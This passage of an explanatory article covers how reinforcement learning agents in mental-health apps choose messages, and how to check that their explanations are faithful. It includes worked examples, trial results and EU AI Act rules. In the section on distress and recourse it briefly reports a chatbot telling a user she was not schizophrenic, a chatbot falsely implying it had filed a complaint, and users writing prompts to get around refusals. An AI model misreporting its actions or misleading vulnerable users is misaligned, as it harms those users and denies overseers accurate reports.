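# Explaining the choices of reinforcement learning agents in emotionally sensitive settings, and checking the explanations

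## What is a learned policy, and which emotionally sensitive decisions does one make?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each choice, the agent receives a number that scores the result, but it is not told what the right choice was. Over many rounds, it comes to favour choices that tend to score well. The rule it learns from data for making choices is its policy.

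Some reinforcement learning agents now make small decisions about people who are anxious, depressed or distressed. A patient or clinician may reasonably ask why an agent did what it did, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning works on such questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

### Three places where an agent decides

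The simplest case is choosing a daily text message. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) describes StayWell, a 60-day programme in which an agent picked one of six categories of coping tip each day, or no tip. The agent's goal was to raise the mood rating that participants texted back. In a trial of 1,121 adults, depression and anxiety scores fell in every group, with no statistically significant difference between groups.

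An agent can also advise a professional. In *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics*, Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2023) trained one on transcripts of past therapy sessions to suggest which topic the therapist should discuss next.

In a chatbot, the agent may choose the kind of reply before the reply is written. *Convert Language Model into a Value-based Strategic Planner* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that picks a support strategy, a labelled type of reply such as asking a question or reflecting feelings. A separate language model then writes a reply that fits the strategy.

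### State, action, reward, policy

The state is the information about the person and the moment that the policy uses to choose an action. In StayWell, it included the day of the week, the person's average mood over the past week, and the type and timing of earlier messages. An action is one of the options the agent can choose, such as sending a tip about distress tolerance.

The state an agent acts on contains less than a person's state of mind. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the condition of the world, what the agent observes of it, and the internal record on which the agent acts, and notes that researchers often simplify by treating all three as one. This is a big simplification when the person is distressed, because how they feel is part of the world, while the agent has only a digit they typed yesterday or an estimate that another program made from their words.

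The reward is the number an agent is trained to increase, and in all these systems it is a proxy for helping someone. StayWell used the daily mood rating, from 1 to 9. Lin and colleagues used the transcript to estimate the working alliance, which is how far therapist and patient agree on goals and tasks and trust each other. Choosing a reward is harder for conversation because there is no single correct empathetic reply to compare against. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common workaround, in which an evaluator scores each reply against written criteria, and criticizes it because the priorities among those criteria usually stay fixed for the whole dialogue. The same person may want reassurance at the start and practical advice twenty minutes later.

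Here s is the state, a is the action and r is the reward. A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions, with π(a | s) the probability of taking action a in state s.

### An example with three messages

Suppose that an agent decides each morning whether to send someone nothing, a breathing exercise or a suggestion to do some activity. It knows two facts. L is 1 if yesterday's mood was low and 0 otherwise; S is 1 if last night's sleep was short and 0 otherwise. From the person's past ratings it has learned three formulas for today's mood on the nine-point scale:

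- no message: 5.0 − 1.0L − 0.5S
- breathing exercise: 4.8 − 0.4L − 0.5S
- activity suggestion: 5.3 − 1.2L − 0.9S

The numbers are invented, though the design resembles StayWell, which fitted a separate linear regression to each person's data. The policy is to take the action with the highest predicted mood. With two facts there are four states, so the whole policy fits in a table.

| Yesterday's mood | Sleep | No message | Breathing exercise | Activity suggestion | Action chosen |
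|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not low (L = 0) | Not short (S = 0) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | Activity suggestion |
| Not low (L = 0) | Short (S = 1) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | No message |
| Low (L = 1) | Not short (S = 0) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | Breathing exercise |
| Low (L = 1) | Short (S = 1) | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 | Breathing exercise |

*Invented figures: predicted mood today, on a scale from 1 to 9.*

On a morning after low mood and short sleep, the predictions are 3.5, 3.9 and 3.2, and the agent sends the breathing exercise.

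Each of those predictions is an action value, usually written Q(s, a), which estimates how well things will go if the agent takes action a in state s. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines the advantage of one action over another as the difference between their values in the same state, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′). In the bottom row, the breathing exercise has an advantage of 3.9 − 3.5 = 0.4 over sending nothing and 0.7 over the activity suggestion.

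Many textbooks instead define an action's advantage as its value minus the average value of the actions the policy takes in that state. By that definition, the breathing exercise has zero advantage in the bottom row, because the policy always sends it there. Comparing two specific actions suits explanations better, because people usually want to know why they got one message instead of another.

Subtracting the formula for no message from the formula for the breathing exercise gives the exercise's advantage, −0.2 + 0.6L. S cancels out because short sleep lowers both predictions by the same half point, so it has a large effect on the predicted mood but doesn't affect the choice between those two options.

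The agent learns the formulas by correcting them with each new rating. Suppose it predicts a rating of 3.9 for the breathing exercise in the bottom-row state, sends the exercise, and the person replies with a 5. The prediction was 1.1 too low. A simple learning rule moves the estimate a fraction of the way toward the actual rating, so with a fraction of 0.1 the new estimate is 3.9 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 4.01. A regression spreads the correction over its coefficients, so one rating can also change the predictions for other states. StayWell updated its regressions every morning.

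### Looking one step ahead, or further

The agent in the example optimizes only today's rating, not anything later. Such agents are called bandits, after the slot machine. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which the agent picks one of several options, receives a reward and updates its estimate for that option. This method searches for the single best option, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes is seldom suitable, because a treatment that suits one patient can be wrong for another. A contextual bandit, such as the agent in the example, therefore looks at the state before it chooses.

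What a bandit leaves out is that today's action may change tomorrow's state. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) puts the relation neatly, describing full reinforcement learning as a sequence of contextual bandits in which the context depends on earlier states and actions. The action value then has to cover the future as well:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on, assuming the agent follows its policy after the present action. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that at γ = 0 the agent is concerned only with the immediate reward, and that it becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

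Extending the example to two days changes the agent's choice. Yesterday's mood was low and sleep was normal, so the bandit sends the breathing exercise (4.4 against 4.1 for the activity suggestion). Now suppose that the chance of a normal night is 90 per cent after the activity suggestion and 40 per cent after the breathing exercise, and that today's mood does not count as low in either case. From the table, the best available value tomorrow is 5.3 after a normal night and 4.5 after a short one, which averages 5.22 after the activity suggestion and 4.82 after the breathing exercise. With γ = 0.9, the two-day totals are 4.1 + 0.9 × 5.22 = 8.80 for activity and 4.4 + 0.9 × 4.82 = 8.74 for breathing. The far-sighted agent therefore sends the activity suggestion because of its effect on sleep, even though it predicts a slightly worse mood today. Telling the person "this should lift your mood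 this afternoon" would give them the wrong reason.

This longer view suits conversation, where a question asked now may only help several turns later. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional support dialogue, therefore combines immediate progress at each turn with delayed gains. Wang and colleagues print a dialogue about drinking and a strained marriage in which reward and value favor different replies. At one turn, an ordinary language model's reply earned a reward of 4 and their own system's reply earned 3, but theirs had the higher value, 10.1 against 8.0, because their system's later replies scored better. (A discount factor of about 0.85 reproduces both values to within a tenth.) The dialogue illustrates the calculation but is weaker evidence of foresight, because the distressed person's lines come from a recorded conversation and stay the same whichever reply precedes them. The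 lower-scoring reply therefore cannot have caused the better turns that followed.

### Why many agents choose partly at random

The agent in the table always takes the same action in the same state. If it never sends an activity suggestion after a bad day and a bad night, it will never learn whether its estimate of 3.2 is too pessimistic. Švihrová and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between exploring (trying less certain options to learn about them) and exploiting (taking the option that currently looks best). A common way to do both is to choose partly at random.

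Under a simple scheme called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes the action it rates best most of the time and otherwise picks at random. If the agent in the example picks at random, equally among all three options, on a tenth of mornings, the person in the bottom-row state gets the breathing exercise about 93 per cent of the time and each of the other options about 3 per cent.

Thompson sampling ties the randomness to the agent's uncertainty. HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app for physical activity that Ghosh and colleagues analysed, used a version of it. Five times a day, the agent decided whether to send an activity suggestion. The probability of sending one equalled the agent's current estimate of the chance that sending would earn more reward than not sending. In our example, leaving aside the third option, the breathing exercise has an estimated advantage of 0.4 over no message. If the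 agent's uncertainty about that figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6, as it might in the first week, it sends the exercise about 60 per cent of the time. When more data have reduced the standard deviation to 0.4, it sends the exercise about 84 per cent of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues stress that random choice also helps researchers draw causal conclusions from the data afterwards. When chance decides which of two similar mornings gets a message, researchers can more easily attribute a difference in the ratings to the message. Some agents instead choose deterministically, based on past data.

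Randomness complicates explanations. Under the epsilon-greedy scheme, the agent will sometimes suggest an activity to a person on the kind of morning when it rates that suggestion worst. The true reason is that the agent was experimenting, so the explanation "because it tends to help you" would be false.

### Readable policies and after-the-fact explanations

The example policy is readable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow from state to action without a second model to interpret it. After a low day, it sends the breathing exercise. After a better day, it sends nothing if sleep was short and otherwise suggests an activity. A large neural network that chooses strategies for a chatbot is not readable in this sense, even though its output may be a single plain word such as "question".

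For an opaque agent, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the choice that a method separate from the policy produces afterward. Saulières makes much the same distinction between policies that are interpretable by design and explanations that come after learning. His survey classifies a decision tree or other simple model that learns to imitate an opaque agent as an interpretable policy. Under the definition above, such a model is a post-hoc explanation, because a person can read it but the opaque agent made the choice.

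An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the policy's choice, whether or not it sounds convincing. Suppose that in the bottom row the app told the person, "I sent a breathing exercise because you slept badly." The policy would have sent the exercise even if the person had slept well, since the row above has normal sleep and the same action. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, even though it sounds sensible and the person did sleep badly.

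### The three claims inside an explanation

A better sentence for the same morning is "I sent a breathing exercise because your mood was low, and it tends to help you." It contains three separate claims.

"Your mood was low" is the claim about the person, but the agent's evidence is yesterday's rating. The person may have tapped the wrong digit, or had a bad day and woken up fine. Either way, the agent would have acted on L = 1.

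The word "because" expresses the claim about the choice, that low mood is the feature of the state that led to the exercise. The table alone shows that this is true in the example, since the agent sends nothing when L is changed to 0 and sleep stays short. This check tests only the policy, so the result would be the same if the rating were a mistake and the exercise useless.

"It tends to help you" is the claim about the effect. It rests on a predicted gain of 0.4 points over sending nothing, and that prediction can be wrong even if the app reports it faithfully. The person's own diary cannot show whether the message helped on any one day because, as Švihrová and colleagues explain, only one of the possible outcomes is ever observed. The diary does not record the mood that would have followed no message. "Help" here means a better rating this afternoon, not a clinical outcome, which is a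 change on a validated symptom scale such as the PHQ-8 for depression or the GAD-7 for anxiety.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test. What follows is organised around the three claims and a fourth question that testing them can't answer, which is whether reading the explanation helps the person or their clinician.

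## What must an explanation provide when the decision concerns someone in distress?

The information an explanation needs to contain depends on what its reader has to decide. At least three people might want to know why the agent in the example sent a breathing exercise. The person who received it has to decide whether to do it. A clinician has to decide whether to overrule the agent. An auditor, who may work for the company, a hospital or a regulator, mostly looks for patterns across many people rather than at one morning's choice.

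### One morning, three readers

Suppose the agent still picks at random on a tenth of mornings, but did not do so on the morning after low mood and short sleep. Honest accounts of its choice for the three readers might look like this.

| Reader | Account of the choice |
|---|---|
| The person | "You rated yesterday as a low day, so this morning's message is a breathing exercise. After low days, your ratings have tended to be slightly better with it than with no message. If yesterday's rating was a slip, you can correct it here. You can also skip the exercise." |
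| The clinician | Yesterday's mood low, sleep short. Predicted rating today: exercise 3.9, no message 3.5, activity 3.2. Not a random pick. If mood had not been low, the agent would have sent nothing. If sleep had been normal, it would still have sent the exercise. The agent has no data on diagnosis, medication or recent events. |
| The auditor | One row per person per morning, including mornings without a message: state, action, probability of each action, predictions, version of the policy, next rating. |

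*Invented accounts for the example policy.*

The version of the explanation meant for the person is short and gives them something to do if it is wrong. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation has to enable people to challenge a decision. Austria's Sozialministerium similarly says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. When the agent chooses a breathing exercise, a challenge may only mean correcting a mistyped digit. It matters more when the agent's choice keeps someone from help they needed.

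The last line may be the most useful to the clinician. She may know, for example, that this patient panics when asked to concentrate on their breathing. The agent has nowhere to record that, so more data about mood and sleep would not reveal it. The numbers are also useful to her, because a predicted gain of 0.4 on a nine-point scale is a weak reason to override what she knows.

Of the three, only the auditor can find that the example policy never suggests an activity after short sleep, except at random. A night-shift worker or new parent who sleeps badly every night would get a suggestion on only about 3 per cent of mornings, while a good sleeper gets one after almost every better day. The bad sleeper gets none after those days because the prediction for the activity is a tenth of a point lower than for no message (4.4 against 4.5). Every explanation this person reads could be accurate without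 revealing the pattern, and on the mornings that matter most here they get no message, and so no explanation.

The person, the clinician and the auditor each need a different version of the explanation. A person reading the clinician's version on a bad morning would learn that a program expects them to rate the day 3.9 out of 9. A clinician reading the person's version couldn't tell how close the options were, and an auditor couldn't easily count or compare anything in either. But all three versions should come from the same record of the decision, because otherwise the gentle wording for the person can end up giving a different account from the one the clinician reads.

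### What distress does to a reader

A reader who is not in distress could weigh an explanation and ignore it. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Agony of Opacity* that someone in severe distress is less able to do so, and that software for such people should meet a higher standard than ordinary chatbots. They discuss general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have endless possible replies, but most of their reasoning also applies to an agent that picks from a list.

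Pendse and colleagues note that psychotherapy usually opens with a conversation about what the therapist can offer, what stays confidential and what the client can do if it isn't working. People come to chatbots without that preparation. In one interview study they cite, none of the participants had started using chatbots for mental health, and several had started by getting help with programming. Other studies found people turning to chatbots in moments of intense distress, when they had no other support or couldn't afford it. By then a chatbot may have already helped them with tasks like spreadsheets, and some users carry that trust over. One interviewee described its advice as "pure science".

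Distress can change how people read the replies. Continued distress can make people see more threats around them, which affects what they pay attention to, and can lead them to read neutral information as negative or about themselves. It can also make new information harder to take in and reflect on, and make people more likely to jump to conclusions from very little. Acute distress may make people more likely to accept what they read as fact and follow it as an instruction, particularly when it seems to come from an authority.

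Together, these effects could change how someone reads even a plain sentence. "You rated yesterday as a low day" is neutral to the engineer who wrote it, but a depressed reader may take it as a judgement, and an anxious one as a warning that something is getting worse. Either may treat the exercise as an order.

The evidence for this step is broad but indirect. Pendse and colleagues draw on meta-analyses of attention in anxious people and of interpretation in depression, research on delusional thinking, and a study of military personnel under the stress of interrogation. These studies cover different groups under different kinds of strain, and they examine how people think under distress rather than how they read an agent's reasons. Someone with mild depression who gets a text at breakfast may show one of these effects or none.

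The link to chatbots comes from case reports. In one, a chatbot told a user that she wasn't really schizophrenic, and she stopped taking her medication. Such reports show that this can happen, but not how often.

The conclusion follows if opacity harms people more when they are less able to question what they read. Mental healthcare has long addressed this problem through informed consent, which Pendse and colleagues describe as a continuing dialogue about needs and limits more than a form to sign. Chatbots sound authoritative but don't provide that dialogue.

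At least the limits of a system seem to need explaining, however safe its designers have made it. In studies of opaque safeguards, users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot suddenly refused a topic, especially when they couldn't see why that topic was off limits and others weren't. Some then wrote prompts to get around the block. These findings are the paper's best answer to the objection that distressed people need a safer system more than an interpretable one, and that a texting agent limited to six harmless kinds of tip, for instance, might need little explaining.

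### Reflective interpretability and four designs

Pendse and colleagues call their standard reflective interpretability. It has three parts:

- users can actively make sense of how the system produced its output;
- users know the fixed limits of the support, and what kinds of interaction will trigger them;
- the interface encourages users to reflect on the output and interpret it in ways that serve their long-term well-being.

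They deliberately avoid the word "explainability". In their view, an explanation treats the person as someone who receives knowledge from an authority, whereas therapy treats the client as the expert on their own experience. Many therapies work by helping people reinterpret what has happened to them, and on this view a program that announces what a person feels and why would interfere with that.

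Four designs follow, each borrowed from an existing practice in mental healthcare.

Role induction is the opening conversation in psychotherapy. To use it, a chatbot would detect that the talk had turned to mental health, describe what support it can and can't give and how it produces replies, and ask what kind of support the person wants. It would store the answer and refer to it later. A texting programme could do this more simply on the first day, since everyone who joins already knows the subject is their mood.

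Advance directives come from crisis care, where people who are well write down how they want others to treat them in a crisis. Chatbot users who opted in would describe their own warning signs, the resources that help them and the people they trust. The chatbot could then suggest calling a particular friend because the user had asked it to. Such a reason is easy to understand and check because the user wrote it.

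Intervention titration is named after the way psychiatrists adjust a drug and its dose in response to what the patient reports. The chatbot would ask which approaches help and which feel wrong, and could show how the same conversation might have gone under a different kind of therapy. A bandit already tries options and adjusts to ratings, but titration also lets the person see the options and take part in the adjustment.

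Recourse means having somewhere to complain and getting a reply that deals with the complaint. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who believed that ChatGPT had drawn him into delusions and tried to report it. The chatbot gave him the false impression that it had filed a report, and the company's support team replied with boilerplate. Pendse and colleagues propose a formal hub with staff who investigate what went wrong and tell the person why it may have happened.

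This argument draws on clinical literature and practice and doesn't include a test of a system. Pendse and colleagues call for interviews and experiments, and suggest using two existing questionnaires. The State Hope Scale could measure whether the features increase people's sense of agency in their care, and the Program Feedback Scale could measure whether people remain willing to use the service.

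### More information can add authority

The obvious way to fix opacity is to provide more information, and Pendse and colleagues warn that this could backfire. People already tend to treat chatbot output as authoritative, and some experiments have found that they prefer advice they believe comes from an algorithm to advice from a person. An output that arrives with reasons attached may look better founded, so readers may check it less. Researchers seldom find out, since according to one review that the paper cites, fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainability and interpretability included a study with people. (The experiments that do exist on readers of explanations belong with the question of whether reading one helps.)

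Information can also hurt the person who reads it. A chatbot's working notes might include a line about persuading the user to change their beliefs. A therapist may think something similar and keep it private, but a client who read such a line could feel manipulated.

They reply that the design should prompt reflection instead of simply disclosing more. The person should get enough insight, at a suitable pace and time, to keep control of their care. The interface should also show whether an output follows the person's own preferences, a safety rule, or a therapeutic principle.

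The remedy in this reply asks distressed people to reflect more, but the argument for a higher standard relies on evidence that distress makes it harder to reflect on new information. The prompt to reflect also comes from the same authoritative interface, so some people may obey it by simply agreeing with whatever came before. Reflecting before or after the crisis would partly avoid these problems. People can write an advance directive or discuss the program's role on a calm day, and they can make a complaint once the crisis has passed. A question during the crisis also makes help harder to get, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that many people chose chatbots precisely because help was easy to get.

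### Can an interface prompt reflection without a true account?

Suppose the app gives no reason and only asks, "Does a breathing exercise suit you this morning?" The person is the best judge of how they feel, and they can skip the exercise if it doesn't suit them, without knowing how the policy works. Advance directives also work without an explanation of the policy's reasoning, provided the agent obeys them. So a reflective interface can do some good even when the agent behind it is completely opaque.

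If the app falsely says it chose an exercise "because you slept badly", someone who believes it may spend a week trying to sleep better and still get the same exercise after every low day. Because they reflected on a false premise, they learned something untrue about the agent and possibly about themselves.

If the agent suggests an activity at random to learn whether it helps, but the app claims that it "tends to help you", a person who feels worse afterwards may conclude that they have failed at something that normally works for them. The app could instead say "We're trying something different today to learn whether it suits you", which is accurate and makes that conclusion much less likely.

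Titration and recourse depend most on the explanation being true. If the interface offers to show what the agent would have sent under another approach, but a separate language model makes up the answer, the person is choosing based on invented information. Staff who investigate a complaint need to find out what caused the agent's choice, because a plausible but false explanation could lead them to close the case without fixing the fault. The first part of reflective interpretability, making sense of how the system produced its output, also depends on a true explanation.

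Any reasons the interface gives must therefore be faithful, and reflection can't replace faithfulness. When no faithful reason is available, asking a good question without giving a reason is better than giving a convincing reason that may be wrong.

### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, a person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an individual decision from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, as amended to 27 July 2026).

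The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, excluding one group on that list. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Refusing someone a place in therapy might qualify, but choosing between a breathing exercise and no message almost certainly doesn't.

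The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises Annex III as covering fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex III also covers emotion recognition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. An agent that acts on someone's mood therefore meets this definition only if it draws its inferences from such data.

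A typed mood rating doesn't appear to count as biometric data. Messages typed to a chatbot probably don't either, though data from an analysis of someone's face or tone of voice could. As a result, a person who types that they can't go on may have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone whose voice a program has scored for sadness. An app that counts as a medical device can be high-risk by a separate route, Annex I, but Article 86 does not cover it.

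The starting date of the right to an explanation is also uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law often called the Digital Omnibus, kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. It postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. That postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which grants the right, is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. A deployer who received a request today could object on that ground, and the amended dates don't settle whether the objection is valid.

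If a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Someone will have to decide whether learning counts as a design change for an agent that updates its policy every morning.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has an equivalent right.

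Two further rules deal directly with emotion recognition. The first, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. A university counselling service whose agent judged students' distress from their voices would have to rely on the medical exception.

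The other rule is a transparency duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). Deployers must tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). They don't require a deployer to tell anyone why it sent a particular message.

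The amending law gives the auditor limited help. Checking whether an agent treats groups differently usually requires sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. But it does not require them to look for bias in those systems. It also forbids transferring the sensitive data to other parties or giving them access to it, which suits an internal team much better than an outside auditor.

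Rules written for chatbots do little to fill the gap. Pendse and colleagues mention recent regulations that require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, but this reminder doesn't explain why the chatbot asked a particular question. The three-hour rule is also no reason to assume that any other law on companion or mental health chatbots requires reasons for individual replies. Finding out would mean checking the law in each country and, in the United States, in each state.

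### Requirements to test

The needs of the three readers, more than current law, suggest the following requirements for an explanation.

1. It identifies the evidence behind any statement about the person, such as yesterday's rating, and that evidence measures the feeling accurately enough to act on.
2. The features it cites actually drove the choice, so that changing them would change the action or its probability.
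3. It discloses when the agent picked at random or was trying something out.
4. Any claim that the action helps specifies compared with what, over what period and for whom, and has evidence of an effect behind it.
5. The versions for the person, the clinician and the auditor come from one record and do not contradict each other.
6. That record includes the options the agent passed over and the occasions on which it did nothing.
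7. The person can use the explanation to correct a mistake, refuse the suggestion or complain, and the clinician can use it to decide when to overrule the agent.
8. Studies with people in distress show that reading it does them more good than harm.

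## Can a policy be built so that people can read it?

When people can read the policy itself, nobody has to reconstruct the reason for a choice afterwards. Readers can check the claim about the choice directly, as with the table in the example, but they can't check the claims about the person or the effect this way.

Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation, and 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque policy. Twenty of the 54, the largest group, split the policy into a top level that picks a sub-task and a lower level that carries it out. Only 12 of these focus on interpretability, and the lower level can stay opaque even when the top level is readable. A chatbot that picks "ask a question" and leaves the wording to a language model has the same structure.

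### A formula for each person

The agent in the example has three linear formulas for each person, much as StayWell fitted a regression to each participant. A reader can see every fact the agent uses and how much each one counts, and can compare one person's formulas with another's. For the person in the example, the exercise's advantage over no message is −0.2 + 0.6L. If someone else's formula has 0.1 in place of 0.6, the exercise scores lower than no message even after a low day. A clinician could then look up the number behind the explanation "It hasn't helped you much after low days."

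A linear formula is easy to read, but it adds up separate effects and misses those that depend on a combination. Suppose the exercise raises mood by one point only when low mood (L) and short sleep (S) occur together, and otherwise has no effect. If the four possible states are equally common, the best-fitting linear formula for the gain is −0.25 + 0.5L + 0.5S. It predicts a gain of 0.25 after low mood alone or short sleep alone, so the agent prefers the exercise to no message in three states, though it helps in only one. Adding a term for the combination fixes this, but ten facts have 45 possible pairs, and once low mood appears in several pair terms, its own coefficient no longer shows how much it matters.

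Separate formulas also need a lot of data from each person. Over 60 days with seven options, the agent gets fewer than nine days of data per option on average, and from those it has to estimate a starting value and a coefficient for every fact. Pooling data across people makes the estimates steadier, but the explanation "it tends to help you" then means "it tends to help people like you".

### Rules and small trees

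A decision tree tests one condition at a time until it reaches an action. The example policy tests only whether yesterday's mood was low and, if it wasn't, whether sleep was short.

Decision trees can handle combinations that a linear formula misses, but they grow quickly. Three yes-or-no questions in a row can lead to 8 endings, and ten can lead to 1,024. A tree that size can be readable for the person who received a message but not for an auditor. The recipient only has to follow the ten questions on their own path, while an auditor who wants to know how the policy treats everyone has to read up to 1,024 paths.

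Making a tree smaller usually reduces its performance. If the example tree can use only mood, its best version sends the exercise after a low day and an activity suggestion after a better day. This choice is wrong only after a better day with short sleep, when the predicted mood is 4.4 with an activity suggestion and 4.5 with no message. If the four states are equally common, the average loss in predicted mood is 0.025 points on a nine-point scale.

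That average does not show how much the messages change for some people. The night-shift worker who sleeps badly every night gets almost no activity suggestions under the full policy, but gets one after every better day under the shorter tree. Whether that is an improvement depends on more than predicted mood, so anyone who simplifies a policy should check whose messages change as well as the average loss.

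### A tree that copies a neural network

When only a neural network performs well enough, developers can train a decision tree to imitate it. They run the network, record the action it takes in each state, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. Often they also let the tree choose actions for a while, then train it on what the network would have done in the states the tree reached. Without this step, a small early mistake can lead to states that are missing from the tree's training examples. Some methods also give more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

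The effect of the tree's remaining errors depends on which model chooses the actions. If the tree replaces the network, its explanations are faithful because it makes the choices itself, but where it differs from the network, its actions are usually somewhat worse. If the network still chooses and the tree only explains, performance doesn't suffer, but the explanation is false wherever the two disagree.

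The one-question tree, used as a copy of the full example policy, agrees with it in three states out of four. But it is wrong for the night-shift worker after every better day, when it predicts that the agent will suggest an activity and the real agent sends nothing.

### Keeping the goals separate

A readable policy can still hide a trade-off if its designers combined several goals into one reward before training. Li's (2026) master's thesis, *Balancing Stakeholder Needs in Adolescent mHealth Personalization Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the goals separate for longer. It studies Grow It!, an app that gives young people daily challenges to build coping skills, using data from 317 participants aged 16 to 25 in an earlier trial.

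Li's agent has five goals. It tries to suggest challenges that the person will complete, enjoy and find useful, that make them willing to come back, and that add variety to the coping skills they practise. The method finds the best policy for each of many sets of weights on these goals, then discards any policy that another matches on every goal and beats on at least one. Each remaining policy still maximises a weighted sum of the goals, but people can compare several weightings before choosing one.

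The policies are small enough to print in full. Four features on seven-point scales would have given 2,401 states, far too many for the 3,471 usable records. Li therefore kept three features (tiredness, available time and motivation) at two or three levels each, which gives 12 states. Li left emotional data out of the state because people may not want to share it. The app's 103 challenges were grouped into three clusters, and each of the six actions specifies a cluster and whether to favour the kind of coping skill the person has practised least.

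With such a short table, the agent treats everyone at the same level alike, but a clinician can read all 12 rows and object to one before anybody uses the app. Under the policy that favours the experts' goals, for example, a tired young person with plenty of time and medium or high motivation gets a challenge from the difficult cluster, which participants had rated lowest for both enjoyment and usefulness. The table doesn't show the reason for that choice. To find it, the clinician would need the estimated effects behind the row, and some combinations of state and action have as few as seven records.

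Li tested the policies on 1,000 simulated users over 28 days.

| Policy | Challenges completed | Enjoyment | Usefulness | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66% | 4.36 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
| Usefulness only | 78% | 5.60 | 3.29 | 0.58 |
| Variety only | 62% | 3.79 | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| All five goals weighted equally | 75% | 5.23 | 2.89 | 0.90 |
| Experts' goals first | 75% | 5.16 | 2.79 | 0.90 |
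| User picks from up to three options | 80% | 5.62 | 3.17 | 0.82 |

*Selected results from Li's simulation. Challenges that users skipped count as zero for enjoyment and usefulness.*

The two goals conflict. A policy trained only for usefulness leads people to practise less varied skills than random choice does, and people complete fewer challenges when the policy is trained only for variety. The variety-only policy doesn't achieve the most variety, because Li measured variety among completed challenges and its users skipped more challenges. People therefore can't reliably predict what an agent will achieve from what it was trained to increase.

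Letting users pick beat random choice on every measure in the table and on the two others Li used. It also gives people a true and simple reason for the last step, that they chose the challenge themselves. But some of its success comes from Li's assumption that choosing makes people more likely to complete a challenge. Li raised the chance of completion under this policy by about 3 percentage points because people in the original trial who could switch challenges completed slightly more of them. Without that increase, the completion rate would be about 77 per cent, slightly below that of the usefulness-only policy. Much of the gain in enjoyment also comes from people skipping fewer challenges. Enjoyment was 29 per cent above random choice when skipped challenges count as zero, but only about 6 per cent above it among completed challenges.

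Li built the simulated users from the same records that trained the policies, which favours the trained policies over random choice. Every policy except random choice is a small table, so the results can't show how much a neural network would have gained.

### Emotion in the state and a limit on harm

Li avoided emotional data, but a proposal by Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, puts emotion at the centre. They want an agent for behavioural health that keeps people engaged without upsetting or endangering them, and they argue that their design also makes it easier to interpret. The state has three parts:

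sₜ = [uₜ, hₜ, eₜ]

Here u holds slowly changing facts about the person, such as diagnosis and demographics, and h holds their history of engagement with the programme. The last part, e, describes their emotional condition. A separate model produces e from sources such as the sentiment of their messages, their tone of voice or their own report of how ready they feel.

The reward combines three things:

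R = w_eng · r_eng + w_emo · r_emo − w_safety · (1 if the action violates a safety rule, otherwise 0)

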